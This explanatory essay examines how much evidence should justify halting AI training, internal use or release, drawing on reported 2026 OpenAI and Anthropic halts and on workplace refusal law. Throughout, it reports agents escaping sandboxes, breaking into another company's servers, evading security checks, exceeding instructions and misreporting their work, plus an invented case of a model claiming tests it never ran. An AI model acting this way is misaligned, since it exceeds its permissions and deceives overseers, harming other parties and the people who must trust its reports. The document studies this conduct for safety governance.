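# How much evidence should be needed to stop AI work when the hazard is uncertain

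## What a halt is and what an evidence standard decides

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes stop their own work because someone fears that it is dangerous. A halt is a decision to stop the training, internal use or release of an AI model, fully or partly, for any length of time. The person who asks for one can rarely prove the danger. Odd behaviour in a test may have a harmless cause, the harm may be months away, and specialists may disagree about the same records. Someone therefore has to set an evidence standard, which is the amount of support a claim of danger needs before it justifies a halt.

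An episode from September 2026 shows what can happen when staff are unsure of the rule. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the internet restrictions of its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment in which it was training, and reached an outside chatbot. A monitoring system caught this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said this happened because the run had failed to stop automatically, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The company has since built a central switch that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, cuts off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, though that decision still needs a reason.

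### What a developer can stop

Pre-training is the long and costly first stage in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. In a later reinforcement learning run, the model learns by trial and error from scores given to its attempts. A program called a grader often does the scoring, and engineers call the task and its setting an environment. Fortune (2026) describes a known weakness of this method called reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the score in a way its trainers did not intend, for instance by cheating on the task.

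Developers have halted both stages. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, while smaller research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it meant to deploy, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. A halt can also undo training already done. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it discarded three days of a reinforcement learning run after the model began to behave oddly, and resumed from an earlier saved copy.

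Internal use covers everything a developer does with a model on its own premises, including testing and research. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused staff access to a model built for very long tasks, then restored limited access once it had new evaluations and better monitoring. Anthropic holds that keeping a system inside the company, away from the public, does not remove the risk, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

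Release is the stage that outsiders notice. In September 2026 OpenAI postponed its GPT-6.1 Astra model over its own researchers' safety concerns, according to 444.hu's *Az Open AI biztonsági okok miatt nem meri közzétenni a Chat GPT* (2026). The halt covered only that release, and Exame notes that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November.

The word "halt" covers both a researcher stopping one job for an hour and a chief executive delaying a flagship model by six weeks. These decisions probably require different evidence.

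### False halts and missed halts

A decision about whether to halt work can be wrong in two ways. A false halt stops work over a hazard that is not real, and a missed halt is a failure to stop work when the hazard is real.

Software monitors routinely cause small false halts. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The company made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less. People tend to discover missed halts through the damage that follows. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff looked into an alert on 27 June and decided that an evaluation could continue, weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

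The terms "false halt" and "missed halt" describe how a decision turned out, not whether it was sensible. Someone who smells gas and clears the building has acted sensibly, even if the smell turns out to come from a drain and the halt was therefore false. The outcome may also stay unknown, because nobody can observe what a cancelled run would have done. For any given quality of evidence, a laxer standard for stopping will produce more false halts and fewer missed ones. How to balance the two depends on the losses each causes. The formula for this is based on the threshold probability, which is the probability of a real hazard above which a halt is expected to prevent more loss than it causes.

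### Four questions inside one argument

Two engineers who agree on every fact may still disagree about the burden of proof. One wants evidence that the work is dangerous before stopping it, and the other wants evidence that it is safe before continuing. The burden of proof is only one of four questions that people conflate when they ask whether there is "enough evidence" to stop.

The most familiar thing an evidence standard sets is how likely it must be that a hazard is real before work stops. A slight chance may be enough, or the hazard may have to be likely or close to certain. The standard can give this threshold as a number or as a word such as "likely", which somebody will have to interpret, possibly at short notice.

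The burden of proof determines which side loses if the question stays unresolved. Under OpenAI's alert procedure, when monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. If the rule instead required a pause only when the teams established within 30 minutes that the alert was genuine, the activity would continue after every unresolved alert, on the same evidence. The actual procedure also sets a higher standard for dismissing an alert, which takes a conclusive finding, than for raising one, which takes only a likely violation.

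A developer can also place the burden of proof on continuing the work, even before anything has gone wrong. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI requires researchers to have an approved safety case linked to every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

An evidence standard also decides which kinds of evidence count. One kind is a record of what a model did. A second is a test of what it can do, whose result a developer can compare with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability set in advance at which stricter safeguards or a halt are due. A third comes from interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally as opposed to what it says or does. OpenAI already runs detectors over its models' internal activity as the first layer of its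 monitoring. The fourth kind, and the most disputed, is the judgement of an experienced person. A rule that admitted only incidents as evidence would have ruled out Anthropic's six-week postponement. According to UA.News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused it and that the company wanted a higher level of safety than it yet had.

Timing is the easiest of the four to overlook. A developer can apply its test before a halt, so that work continues while people argue, or after work has stopped, to review the halt. How much protection the test gives depends heavily on this timing. A prior check can let problems through. Anthropic reports that its automated monitors flagged suspect training environments and a human then had to rule on each flag. In some cases, reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in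 training longer than they should have.

### Three standards: starting, continuing, protecting

A halt needs evidence standards for starting it, keeping it in force, and protecting the person who called it, and these need not match. Industrial safety programs have long separated them under stop-work authority, the rule that any worker may, and should, stop a task that seems unsafe.

SLAC's *Stop Work Procedure* (2025), which governs work at a US particle accelerator laboratory, sets a very low standard of evidence for starting a halt. A worker told to stop must do so "even if it is only a perceived hazard". The worker and the person who raised the concern then discuss the reason. If the danger is not imminent and they can resolve the matter between them, work continues. If they remain unsure, the matter goes to a supervisor.

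An imminent danger triggers a more demanding process. The supervisor must update the list of hazards and controls with the results of an investigation, and five people must sign a form before the work restarts: a department head, two safety officials, an associate laboratory director and the manager of the building. Anyone in the process who thinks the restart is unjustified may appeal. By then, whether the stop stays in force depends on the state of the investigation and the controls, and no longer on the original perception of danger.

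SLAC cites a federal regulation that sets another test for refusing a task: the worker must have a "reasonable belief" that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm. A right to refuse is of little use if people lose their jobs for using it, so in practice legal tests like this one determine when workers who refuse are protected.

"Stop when in doubt" rules mostly concern starting a halt and protecting the person who called it. They give little guidance on how long doubt alone may hold up the work, so citing them to support a six-month pause in training misapplies them.

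Whether someone who gives a warning is protected can also depend on more than the warning's merits. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* describes the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers, which became public on 1 October 2026. The case did not involve a halt. OpenAI accuses the researchers of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. They reply that they acted within their duties, and OpenAI's head maintains that the company does not dismiss people for voicing concerns. An OpenAI research manager wrote that he fully agreed with their recommendations on keeping models' reasoning open to inspection. A developer needs one test for whether a warning is sound and another for whether the person who gave it acted properly.

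### From hunch to proof

Support for a claim of danger comes in grades. A worker on a scaffold can illustrate all of them.

| Rung | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hunch | A sense of danger without a reason attached | The platform feels wrong today, and the worker cannot say why |
| Good-faith belief | A belief in danger that is honestly held, whether or not it is well founded | He is sure it will collapse, because a scaffold in another city did last week |
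| Reasonable belief | A belief that a competent person with the same information could hold, even if it proves wrong | He sees a loose tie and rust at a joint, and knows that a heavy load of bricks is due |
| Objective evidence | Facts that others can inspect and check | The frame leans four centimetres from the vertical, and anyone with a plumb line can measure it |
| Proof | Evidence that leaves no serious room for doubt | An identical platform gives way in a test at its rated load |

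Each rung measures something different. Good faith is about honesty, reasonableness is about how well a belief fits the available information, and objective evidence is about facts that don't depend on what anyone believes. A photograph of one rust spot is objective but shows very little, and the reasonable belief of a scaffolder with thirty years' experience may deserve more weight. A higher rung makes a claim easier for others to check, which usually makes it more likely to be true.

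A lack of proof that something is safe is not a separate level on the scale of evidence. Stopping work for that reason shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to continue, who must then show that the work is safe, with their evidence judged on the same scale.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. A developer is in the third week of a reinforcement learning run on a new model. A reviewer has gone through 200,000 transcripts, the written records of the model's attempts at its tasks, and found 14 in which the model misreports what it did. In one, it says it ran a set of software tests that it never ran. She wants to stop the run because she fears the model is learning to deceive the people who oversee it. A colleague blames a faulty grader. He thinks the grader gives full marks to any report of passed tests without checking that the tests were run, and the model has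 simply learned to write what earns the marks. Neither can show by the end of the day that the other is wrong, and the run is still going.

An evidence standard decides whether 14 transcripts in 200,000, or about one in 14,000, are enough to stop the run. It also decides whether the run continues until morning if the two of them still disagree tonight, and whether transcripts are sufficient or she must show what goes on inside the model. It settles whether she must persuade her colleague first or may stop the run and defend the decision on Monday, and whether she will be blamed for the lost days if the grader turns out to be the cause of the problem.

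Her position on the ladder depends on the claim. The transcripts are objective evidence that the model wrote 14 false reports, since anyone with access can read them. She has at most a reasonable belief that continuing to train the model is dangerous. Even if her colleague is right that the grader is faulty, the fault might be creating a real hazard. Anthropic has found that environments open to cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct at odds with what the developers intend.

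There are four main views of what should be enough to stop such a run. Under the first, the reviewer may stop it if she honestly believes it is dangerous and a competent person with the same information could believe so too. Under the second, she needs objective evidence of the danger that other people can check. Under the third, the run should stop until those who want to continue have shown that it is safe. Under the fourth, weak evidence is enough for a provisional halt, which has a time limit and is used to investigate the hazard, but a long halt requires strong evidence.

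## What evidence AI developers have stopped work on

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed at least seven halts between July and November 2026. They described the triggers in some detail but rarely said what standard of evidence they used, so readers have to infer it from what each company knew when it stopped. The evidence ranged from a break-in at another company to no specific evidence.

### Harm already done

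OpenAI halted work in July and August after real damage had occurred. Its agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, broke into Hugging Face's servers during internal tests of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the intrusion began in earnest on 11 July, and the agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI began stopping the test runs after an alert on 19 July, and its investigators linked the runs to the break-in a day later.

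OpenAI then stopped far more than those tests. It paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, and examined each job separately before letting it resume. This shifted the burden of proof, because research that used to continue by default now had to qualify to resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was in addition to this, and the hold on the largest planned run lasted until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Before starting that run, OpenAI wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment", meaning that its models behave as intended.

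OpenAI has given more than one reason for these halts. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company also cited the growing abilities of Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes a broader reason from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

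In late May, weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team observed an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. After an outage on 4 July, the security team closed the weaknesses it knew of and evaluations resumed, but the leaders handling that incident did not understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The May observations were objective evidence, since colleagues could have checked them. Requiring less evidence would have made little difference while the people who could stop the work did not have the evidence or did not understand it.

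Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that became public in late July. In one of them, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

Anthropic disclosed this pause around the start of September. In mid-August, according to Axios, it had sounded more confident and said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The two positions are compatible if the pause covered only some training, as Nolan's account suggests. But an outsider could hardly have told from the August statement what evidence Anthropic would consider enough for a pause.

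### Misbehaviour without known damage

OpenAI has twice stopped work because a model crossed a boundary, although no serious damage followed. In one case, disclosed on 20 July, it paused a model for very long tasks. During limited internal use, the model had spent about an hour getting round its restrictions to post results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only internally. On another task it evaded a security check and wrote openly that it was doing so. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught such behaviour, so the evidence came from watching the model in use.

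To decide whether staff could use the model again, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of those, the model tried to get into other employees' computing sessions without a good reason. A stricter reviewer might have rated that attempt as more severe and kept the halt in force. Anthropic also relied on conduct alone when it discarded three days of a run after a model behaved oddly.

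OpenAI's September pause was based on the logs of a single agent, though reports disagree about what prompted it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) links the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. The company had disclosed those incidents on Friday 25 September, hours before deciding to pause, and they did not appear to expose any non-public information.

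OpenAI paused training of its top models after an agent in training escaped its sandbox on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot, according to the company's own report, quoted at length in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The agent sent a few test questions and then 18 more, and OpenAI reported no damage from them. The company was alarmed because it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

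OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any work in which those models used tools. It also abandoned the model from that run, even though the training had been correctly penalising this behaviour. The wider pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed the repair and further tested its own systems by attacking them.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. One incident in one run therefore led OpenAI to discover other weaknesses, which counts in favour of stopping a wide range of work on narrow evidence. Outsiders have confirmed little of the repair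 work. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported separate weaknesses in October and said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those.

### A capability that OpenAI could not rule out

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had expert assessments and a few days of internal test results. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

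The hazard was what Astra might be able to do, and nobody alleged that it had done anything wrong. "Cannot rule out" is a low standard for a finding of that kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets its capability thresholds, requires a model that reaches the Critical level to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development", whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI applied this rule to a model that only might have reached that level.

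Further testing confirmed the suspicion. OpenAI reports that by 1 September, Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of how well models write attacks for known flaws. In expert-led tests, it had also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and had turned them into working attacks. OpenAI then designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

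However, when OpenAI tested Astra's conduct by planting forbidden targets as bait, Astra never tried to attack them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of tests. Astra had the capability, but these results do not show whether anything would have gone wrong under the old controls.

### Poor test results

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model had done badly in alignment tests. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the blogger thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

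OpenAI was comparing a new model with one already in use. This comparison is easier to apply than most tests of danger because it doesn't require an estimate of how much harm the new model would do. But a new model exactly as bad as the old one would pass.

Altman said OpenAI withheld the model in the "normal course" of business because it would not have been good for users. The company kept the base model for further reinforcement learning and said the case was separate from the pause in training that month. A developer can withhold a disappointing product without believing that it is dangerous, so this case is weak evidence of how much evidence of danger OpenAI requires before it stops work.

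### No specific finding

Anthropic's delay of its next pre-training run is the only one of the seven halts where the company named no trigger. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Amodei says the cause was neither a safety incident nor "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred".

Amodei's reasons for the delay are general. In September he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He announced the delay in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong". His delay went further than that, since he did not claim that anything looked wrong.

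Anthropic delayed the training mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The company may extend the delay if this work has not produced proper results by January, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. It also postponed some product launches to improve its tools for detecting misuse, and held back full internal use of one advanced model for more testing and monitoring. Amodei said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though perhaps no single issue prompted the delay.

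### Length and cost

| Halt | What stopped | Length | Reported cost | What ended it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model | Staff access to one model | Not stated; over some weeks before 20 July | None | New tests, training and monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, after Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | "Great cost and delays" to research | Stronger security and monitoring | OpenAI |
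| OpenAI, Astra | Work on Astra that fell short of new controls | Varied by job; many still paused on 18 August | Part of the same "great cost" | Moving each job to secured systems | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | About six days, to 1 October; permanent for one model | None | Repairs and simulated attacks | The Straits Times |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | One release | Permanent for that version | None | GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | thezvi; Exame |
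| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | None | Not stated | Nolan |
| Anthropic, next model | Pre-training | At least six weeks, from November to January | Six weeks in a close race | Due to end once safeguards improve | StanislavKrym |

The length of a halt had little to do with the strength of the evidence for it. OpenAI had logs of a containment failure in September and stopped for about six days, while Anthropic had no specific finding and stopped for at least six weeks. The time needed for repairs seems to explain the difference better. OpenAI had a known gap to close and test, whereas work to improve alignment in general has no obvious end. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars and that a fixed delay is not what matters, according to Axios.

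None of the accounts estimates the cost of the halt itself. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, an expense that continues after the halt ends. Forlini reports an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million, but this covers only the computing used to investigate the break-in.

Amodei writes that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. How much a developer loses by delaying also depends on who is ahead. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi argued that Anthropic's strong position meant it could hold back its own larger models for a while without much loss.

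Employee pressure, as well as evidence of danger, probably influenced these decisions. More than 1,100 employees of four AI developers had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if needed, and Nolan reports that some in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result of the letter. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without a pause, according to Axios. A company under such pressure might stop on weaker evidence than it would otherwise need.

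### What a strict rule would have delayed

If developers had allowed a halt only on objective evidence that a hazard was real, most of these halts would still have happened at about the same time. Before the summer pauses at both companies and the pause of the long-running model, staff had records of what the models had done. The rule would also have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, provided that test results counted as evidence.

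A strict rule requiring a positive finding would have delayed the Astra halt of 7 August, possibly by as much as 25 days, because OpenAI did not announce such a finding until 1 September. Work would have continued in the meantime under controls that the company already considered too weak for a model of that kind. A milder rule, requiring only checkable evidence that the hazard is possible, would have permitted the halt at once, because the early test results met that standard. The timing of a halt can therefore depend on exactly what the evidence has to show.

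In September, a strict rule would have let OpenAI stop the affected run but perhaps not the others, because the company had proof of a gap in its controls but reported no sign that its other runs had exploited it. If OpenAI had waited for such a sign, it would have kept training on systems in which its own tests soon found more flaws.

Anthropic's six-week delay would have failed the rule altogether. A defender of strict evidence could reply that going ahead without the delay would have done no harm, since nobody has identified a hazard it averted, and that a company may reschedule its own work for any reason. That reply is fair for a chief executive, but it does not help an engineer who has the same general worry and no power over the schedule. None of the seven accounts describes an employee stopping work against a manager's wishes, so they offer little guidance on how much evidence such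 an employee should need.

### Halts that someone refused

The record contains only halts that a developer approved and that later became public, so it omits requests that developers refused. Without a count of requests, nobody can work out how often developers act on weak evidence or how often they reject it. The seven cases may make the companies look more cautious than they are, or less cautious if small stops are routine and go unreported.

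The public does learn of some cases where developers failed to stop work when they should have, but usually because something went wrong. OpenAI described the late May warnings and the evaluations resumed in July after a break-in had forced it to investigate. If the agents had not reached Hugging Face, the public might never have heard of either.

Requests to stop work are easier to see when they come from outside the company. Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its guardrails, according to thezvi. For requests made inside a company, outsiders depend on what managers choose to publish. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Outsiders would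 need a record of the requests developers refused and those they granted to verify that pacing.

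## The case for good-faith reasonable belief

The first of the four views most helps an engineer who fears that a training run is dangerous but has no power over the schedule. Under this view, her honest and reasonable belief is enough to stop the run. She doesn't have to persuade her manager first, and her employer isn't allowed to punish her if the hazard turns out not to be real.

Supporters of this view point out that the people closest to a hazard tend to notice it first. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw warning signs that leaders still did not understand weeks later. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, expects technical staff to be the first to learn of such dangers, some of which could arise before a model finishes training.

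Proof also tends to arrive together with the harm, as when a scaffold's collapse shows that it was unsafe. Demanding proof also discourages reporting. Someone who expects to be unable to provide it has good reason to keep quiet, so managers may never hear of her concern, even when she is right. A rule that asks only for good-faith reasonable belief is permissive, but its two conditions limit abuse. The belief must be honest, which excludes people who use safety as a pretext, and it must be reasonable, which excludes panic.

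Workplace law has used versions of this standard for decades, and court records show how it has worked with real hazards.

### The screens at Whirlpool

At Whirlpool's household appliance plant in Marion, Ohio, 13 miles of overhead conveyors carried parts around the building. The company had hung a steel mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor to catch falling parts, and maintenance workers had to step onto it to clear it. According to the federal appeals court decision in *Marshall v. Whirlpool Corporation* (6th Cir. 1979), several workers had fallen partly through the lighter panels, and one had dropped to the floor and survived. Workers complained to their foremen, without result. On 28 June 1974 a maintenance worker fell through the screen and died.

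Whirlpool then told staff not to walk on the screens and made some repairs. Two maintenance workers pointed out that many dangerous areas remained. They asked the company's safety director for the phone number of the local office of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. He gave it to them, along with veiled threats. The following night the company ordered both men onto the screens. They refused, and it reprimanded them in writing for insubordination.

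The US Secretary of Labor sued on their behalf under his department's rule, 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2), which protects some workers who refuse dangerous tasks. Whirlpool replied that Congress had never given workers such a right. The appeals court upheld the rule, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). According to *Labor and the Supreme Court* (Mounts, 1981), Justice Potter Stewart reasoned that the safety law implied the right because Congress intended to prevent injuries and make employers remove dangers. The Court added that employers need not pay workers for the time they refuse to work.

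The two men had much more than a reasonable belief, since anyone could have confirmed the death and the earlier falls. Whirlpool is therefore good evidence that workers with strong grounds need legal protection, but weaker evidence that workers with little proof do.

### What the American rule requires

Under the rule, employees generally have no right to walk off the job because conditions might be unsafe, and they should complain to the employer or ask for an inspection. The exception has five conditions, which Garrahan (2016) set out for the Labor Department's investigators in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*.

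The worker must refuse in good faith, which OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* explains as genuinely believing that the danger exists. The belief must also be reasonable, meaning that under the rule a reasonable person in the worker's circumstances "would conclude that there is a real danger of death or serious injury". Investigators judge this by what the worker faced at the time, so later finding that the equipment was sound does not defeat the claim.

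OSHA's guidance is inconsistent about how close the danger must be. On its public page, OSHA requires a genuine belief in an "imminent danger", while Garrahan's checklist for investigators states that the risk "need not be 'imminent'". This difference would matter a lot for AI, where the feared harm may be months away.

Another condition is that the worker had no reasonable alternative. Investigators ask whether he could have done a different task, or could easily have done the same task more safely. There must also have been too little time to bring in the safety agency, OSHA. Garrahan describes a labourer who refused to drive a forklift because, he said, nobody had trained him to use it. His employer dismissed him about ten minutes later, and investigators rejected his complaint because he had not called OSHA, without asking whether he had time to. The last condition is that, where possible,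 the worker asked the employer to correct the danger and the employer did not.

A worker who refuses a task takes a considerable risk, because the Sixth Circuit expects him to prove to a judge afterwards that he acted in good faith, that his fear was reasonable, that he had no alternative and that time was short. OSHA closed 165 complaints in the 2014 fiscal year because the refusal did not qualify for protection, and 138 the year after. Its officials also find the rule hard to apply. In 2014, about 22% of the cases before two Labor Department review bodies involved a possible misapplication of it. However, most of the errors Garrahan describes involve the time limit or poor investigation, and few involve the meaning of "reasonable".

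### A cold workshop and a truck with bad brakes

Another American statute, the National Labor Relations Act, requires much less evidence. It protects workers who act together over their working conditions. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962). Seven of the eight machinists on a day shift in Baltimore went home one January morning in 1959 because their workshop was too cold. The temperature had fallen to 11 degrees Fahrenheit and the main furnace had broken down. The company dismissed them and argued that the walkout was pointless because it was already repairing the furnace.

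The Court replied that the reasonableness of a decision to act together "is irrelevant" to whether a labour dispute exists. It added that the men had behaved quite reasonably. They did not have to show that the cold might kill or injure anyone. But this lenient standard applies only to disputes about working conditions, and the Act does not protect action that is violent, unlawful or in breach of contract. Where a contract bans strikes, *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974) requires objective evidence of the danger.

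The law on a lone worker's refusal is closer to the AI case. James Brown drove a rubbish truck in Detroit for City Disposal. One Saturday in May 1979, another driver could not stop truck 244 and nearly hit him. Mechanics promised to repair its brakes over the weekend. On Monday Brown's own truck broke down, and a supervisor told him to drive truck 244. He refused, and asked whether the company meant to "put the garbage ahead of the safety of the men". City Disposal dismissed him that day.

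The union found no merit in Brown's complaint and declined to pursue it. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), the Supreme Court nevertheless held, 5–4, that a lone worker engages in group action when he relies on a right in a union contract. He needs only a "reasonable and honest belief" that the employer is asking for something the contract does not require of him.

The Sixth Circuit appeals court then had to apply this test to a truck that was probably safe, since another driver used it for the rest of that Monday without incident. Brown's refusal was therefore probably a false halt, though only of a single task. The court still ruled for him in *City Disposal Systems Inc v. National Labor Relations Board* (1985), holding that his belief "needed to be reasonable, not correct". The judges noted that he had seen the brakes fail less than 48 hours earlier and knew that the mechanics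 had more repairs than they could handle. When he objected, a supervisor told him that half the trucks had problems, and nobody said that this one had been repaired.

The contract also helped him by placing the burden of proof on the employer. It allowed drivers to refuse unsafe vehicles "unless such refusal is unjustified", and the judges took this to mean the company had to show that a refusal was unjustified. The judges wrote that if the parties had wanted the driver to carry the burden, they would have banned refusals unless the driver could justify them.

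### Refusing a task and stopping everyone's work

Congress had considered letting government inspectors close a dangerous workplace for up to 72 hours without a court order, but dropped the idea. Whirlpool argued that Congress could not have meant to give workers a power it had denied to inspectors. The Sixth Circuit answered that the two powers were quite different, and defended the right to refuse partly because it was not a right to shut down the plant. A worker who refuses a task cannot order any changes, loses pay if there is no other work, and must later satisfy a court that the fear was reasonable.

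Loss of pay matters because Congress had also rejected a proposal that opponents called "strike with pay", fearing that workers would claim a hazard and collect wages for doing nothing. A salaried engineer who stops a training run would lose no wages, so loss of pay would not deter false claims.

Some industry rules allow workers to stop other people's work as well as decline their own. *Management responsibilities and worker rights and responsibilities*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers contractors at US Energy Department sites and uses different wording for the two rights. A worker may decline her own task on a "reasonable belief" that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm to her and that there is too little time for normal procedures. She may stop work when she "discovers" that employees face imminently dangerous conditions or other serious hazards, and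 she must do so "in a justifiable and responsible manner" under the site's procedures.

The word "discovers" suggests that the hazard must be real, so a mistaken worker who stops others may have less protection than one who only declines her own task. This difference may be accidental, since a Department of Energy pamphlet (2015) describes the procedures for both in terms of reasonable belief.

The rule for offshore oil and gas platforms, 30 CFR 250.1930, goes further. OSHAcademy's *Stop Work Authority (SWA)* restates the rule as giving everyone on a platform the authority to stop work without fear of reprisal when a condition "could reasonably be expected to cause" death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. A worker therefore needs only a reasonable expectation of harm to stop work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), people who receive the order must comply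 immediately. Work resumes when the person with final authority on the platform, not the worker who stopped it, decides that the danger does not exist or has passed, and someone must record that decision in writing.

Rail staff have another power that could suit AI companies. The Department of Labor's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* explains that they may refuse not only to work but also to authorise the use of dangerous equipment, track or structures. A reviewer at OpenAI who refused to approve a research job's safety case would be doing something similar.

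The main tests outside the United States also rely on reasonable belief, but they differ in whom they protect and what they let a worker do. Article 13 of Convention 155 of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, sets the international minimum. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, the Canada Labour Code and Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act are national examples.

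| Rule | Evidence standard | Whose danger counts | What the worker may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US general rule | A reasonable person "would conclude" that there is a real danger of death or serious injury | The worker's | Refuse a task |
| US Energy Department sites | "Reasonable belief" to decline a task; the worker "discovers" a hazard to stop work | The worker's to decline; employees' to stop | Decline a task or stop work |
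| US offshore platforms | Harm "could reasonably be expected" | People's and the environment's | Stop anyone's work |
| Convention 155 | "Reasonable justification to believe" that there is an imminent and serious danger | The worker's | Leave the dangerous situation |
| Britain | Danger "reasonably believed to be serious and imminent" | The worker's and other people's | Leave, or take appropriate steps to protect people |
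| Canada, federal | "Reasonable cause to believe" that there is a danger | The worker's and, for some tasks, another employee's | Refuse a task |
| Australia, model law | "Reasonable concern" about a serious risk from immediate or imminent exposure | The worker's | Stop or refuse one's own work |

Britain's protection for workers who take "appropriate steps" could cover stopping a machine that threatens someone else. Australian law lets trained, elected health and safety representatives direct the workers they represent to stop work, usually after consulting the employer, but it doesn't give ordinary workers that power.

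### Company policies ask for less

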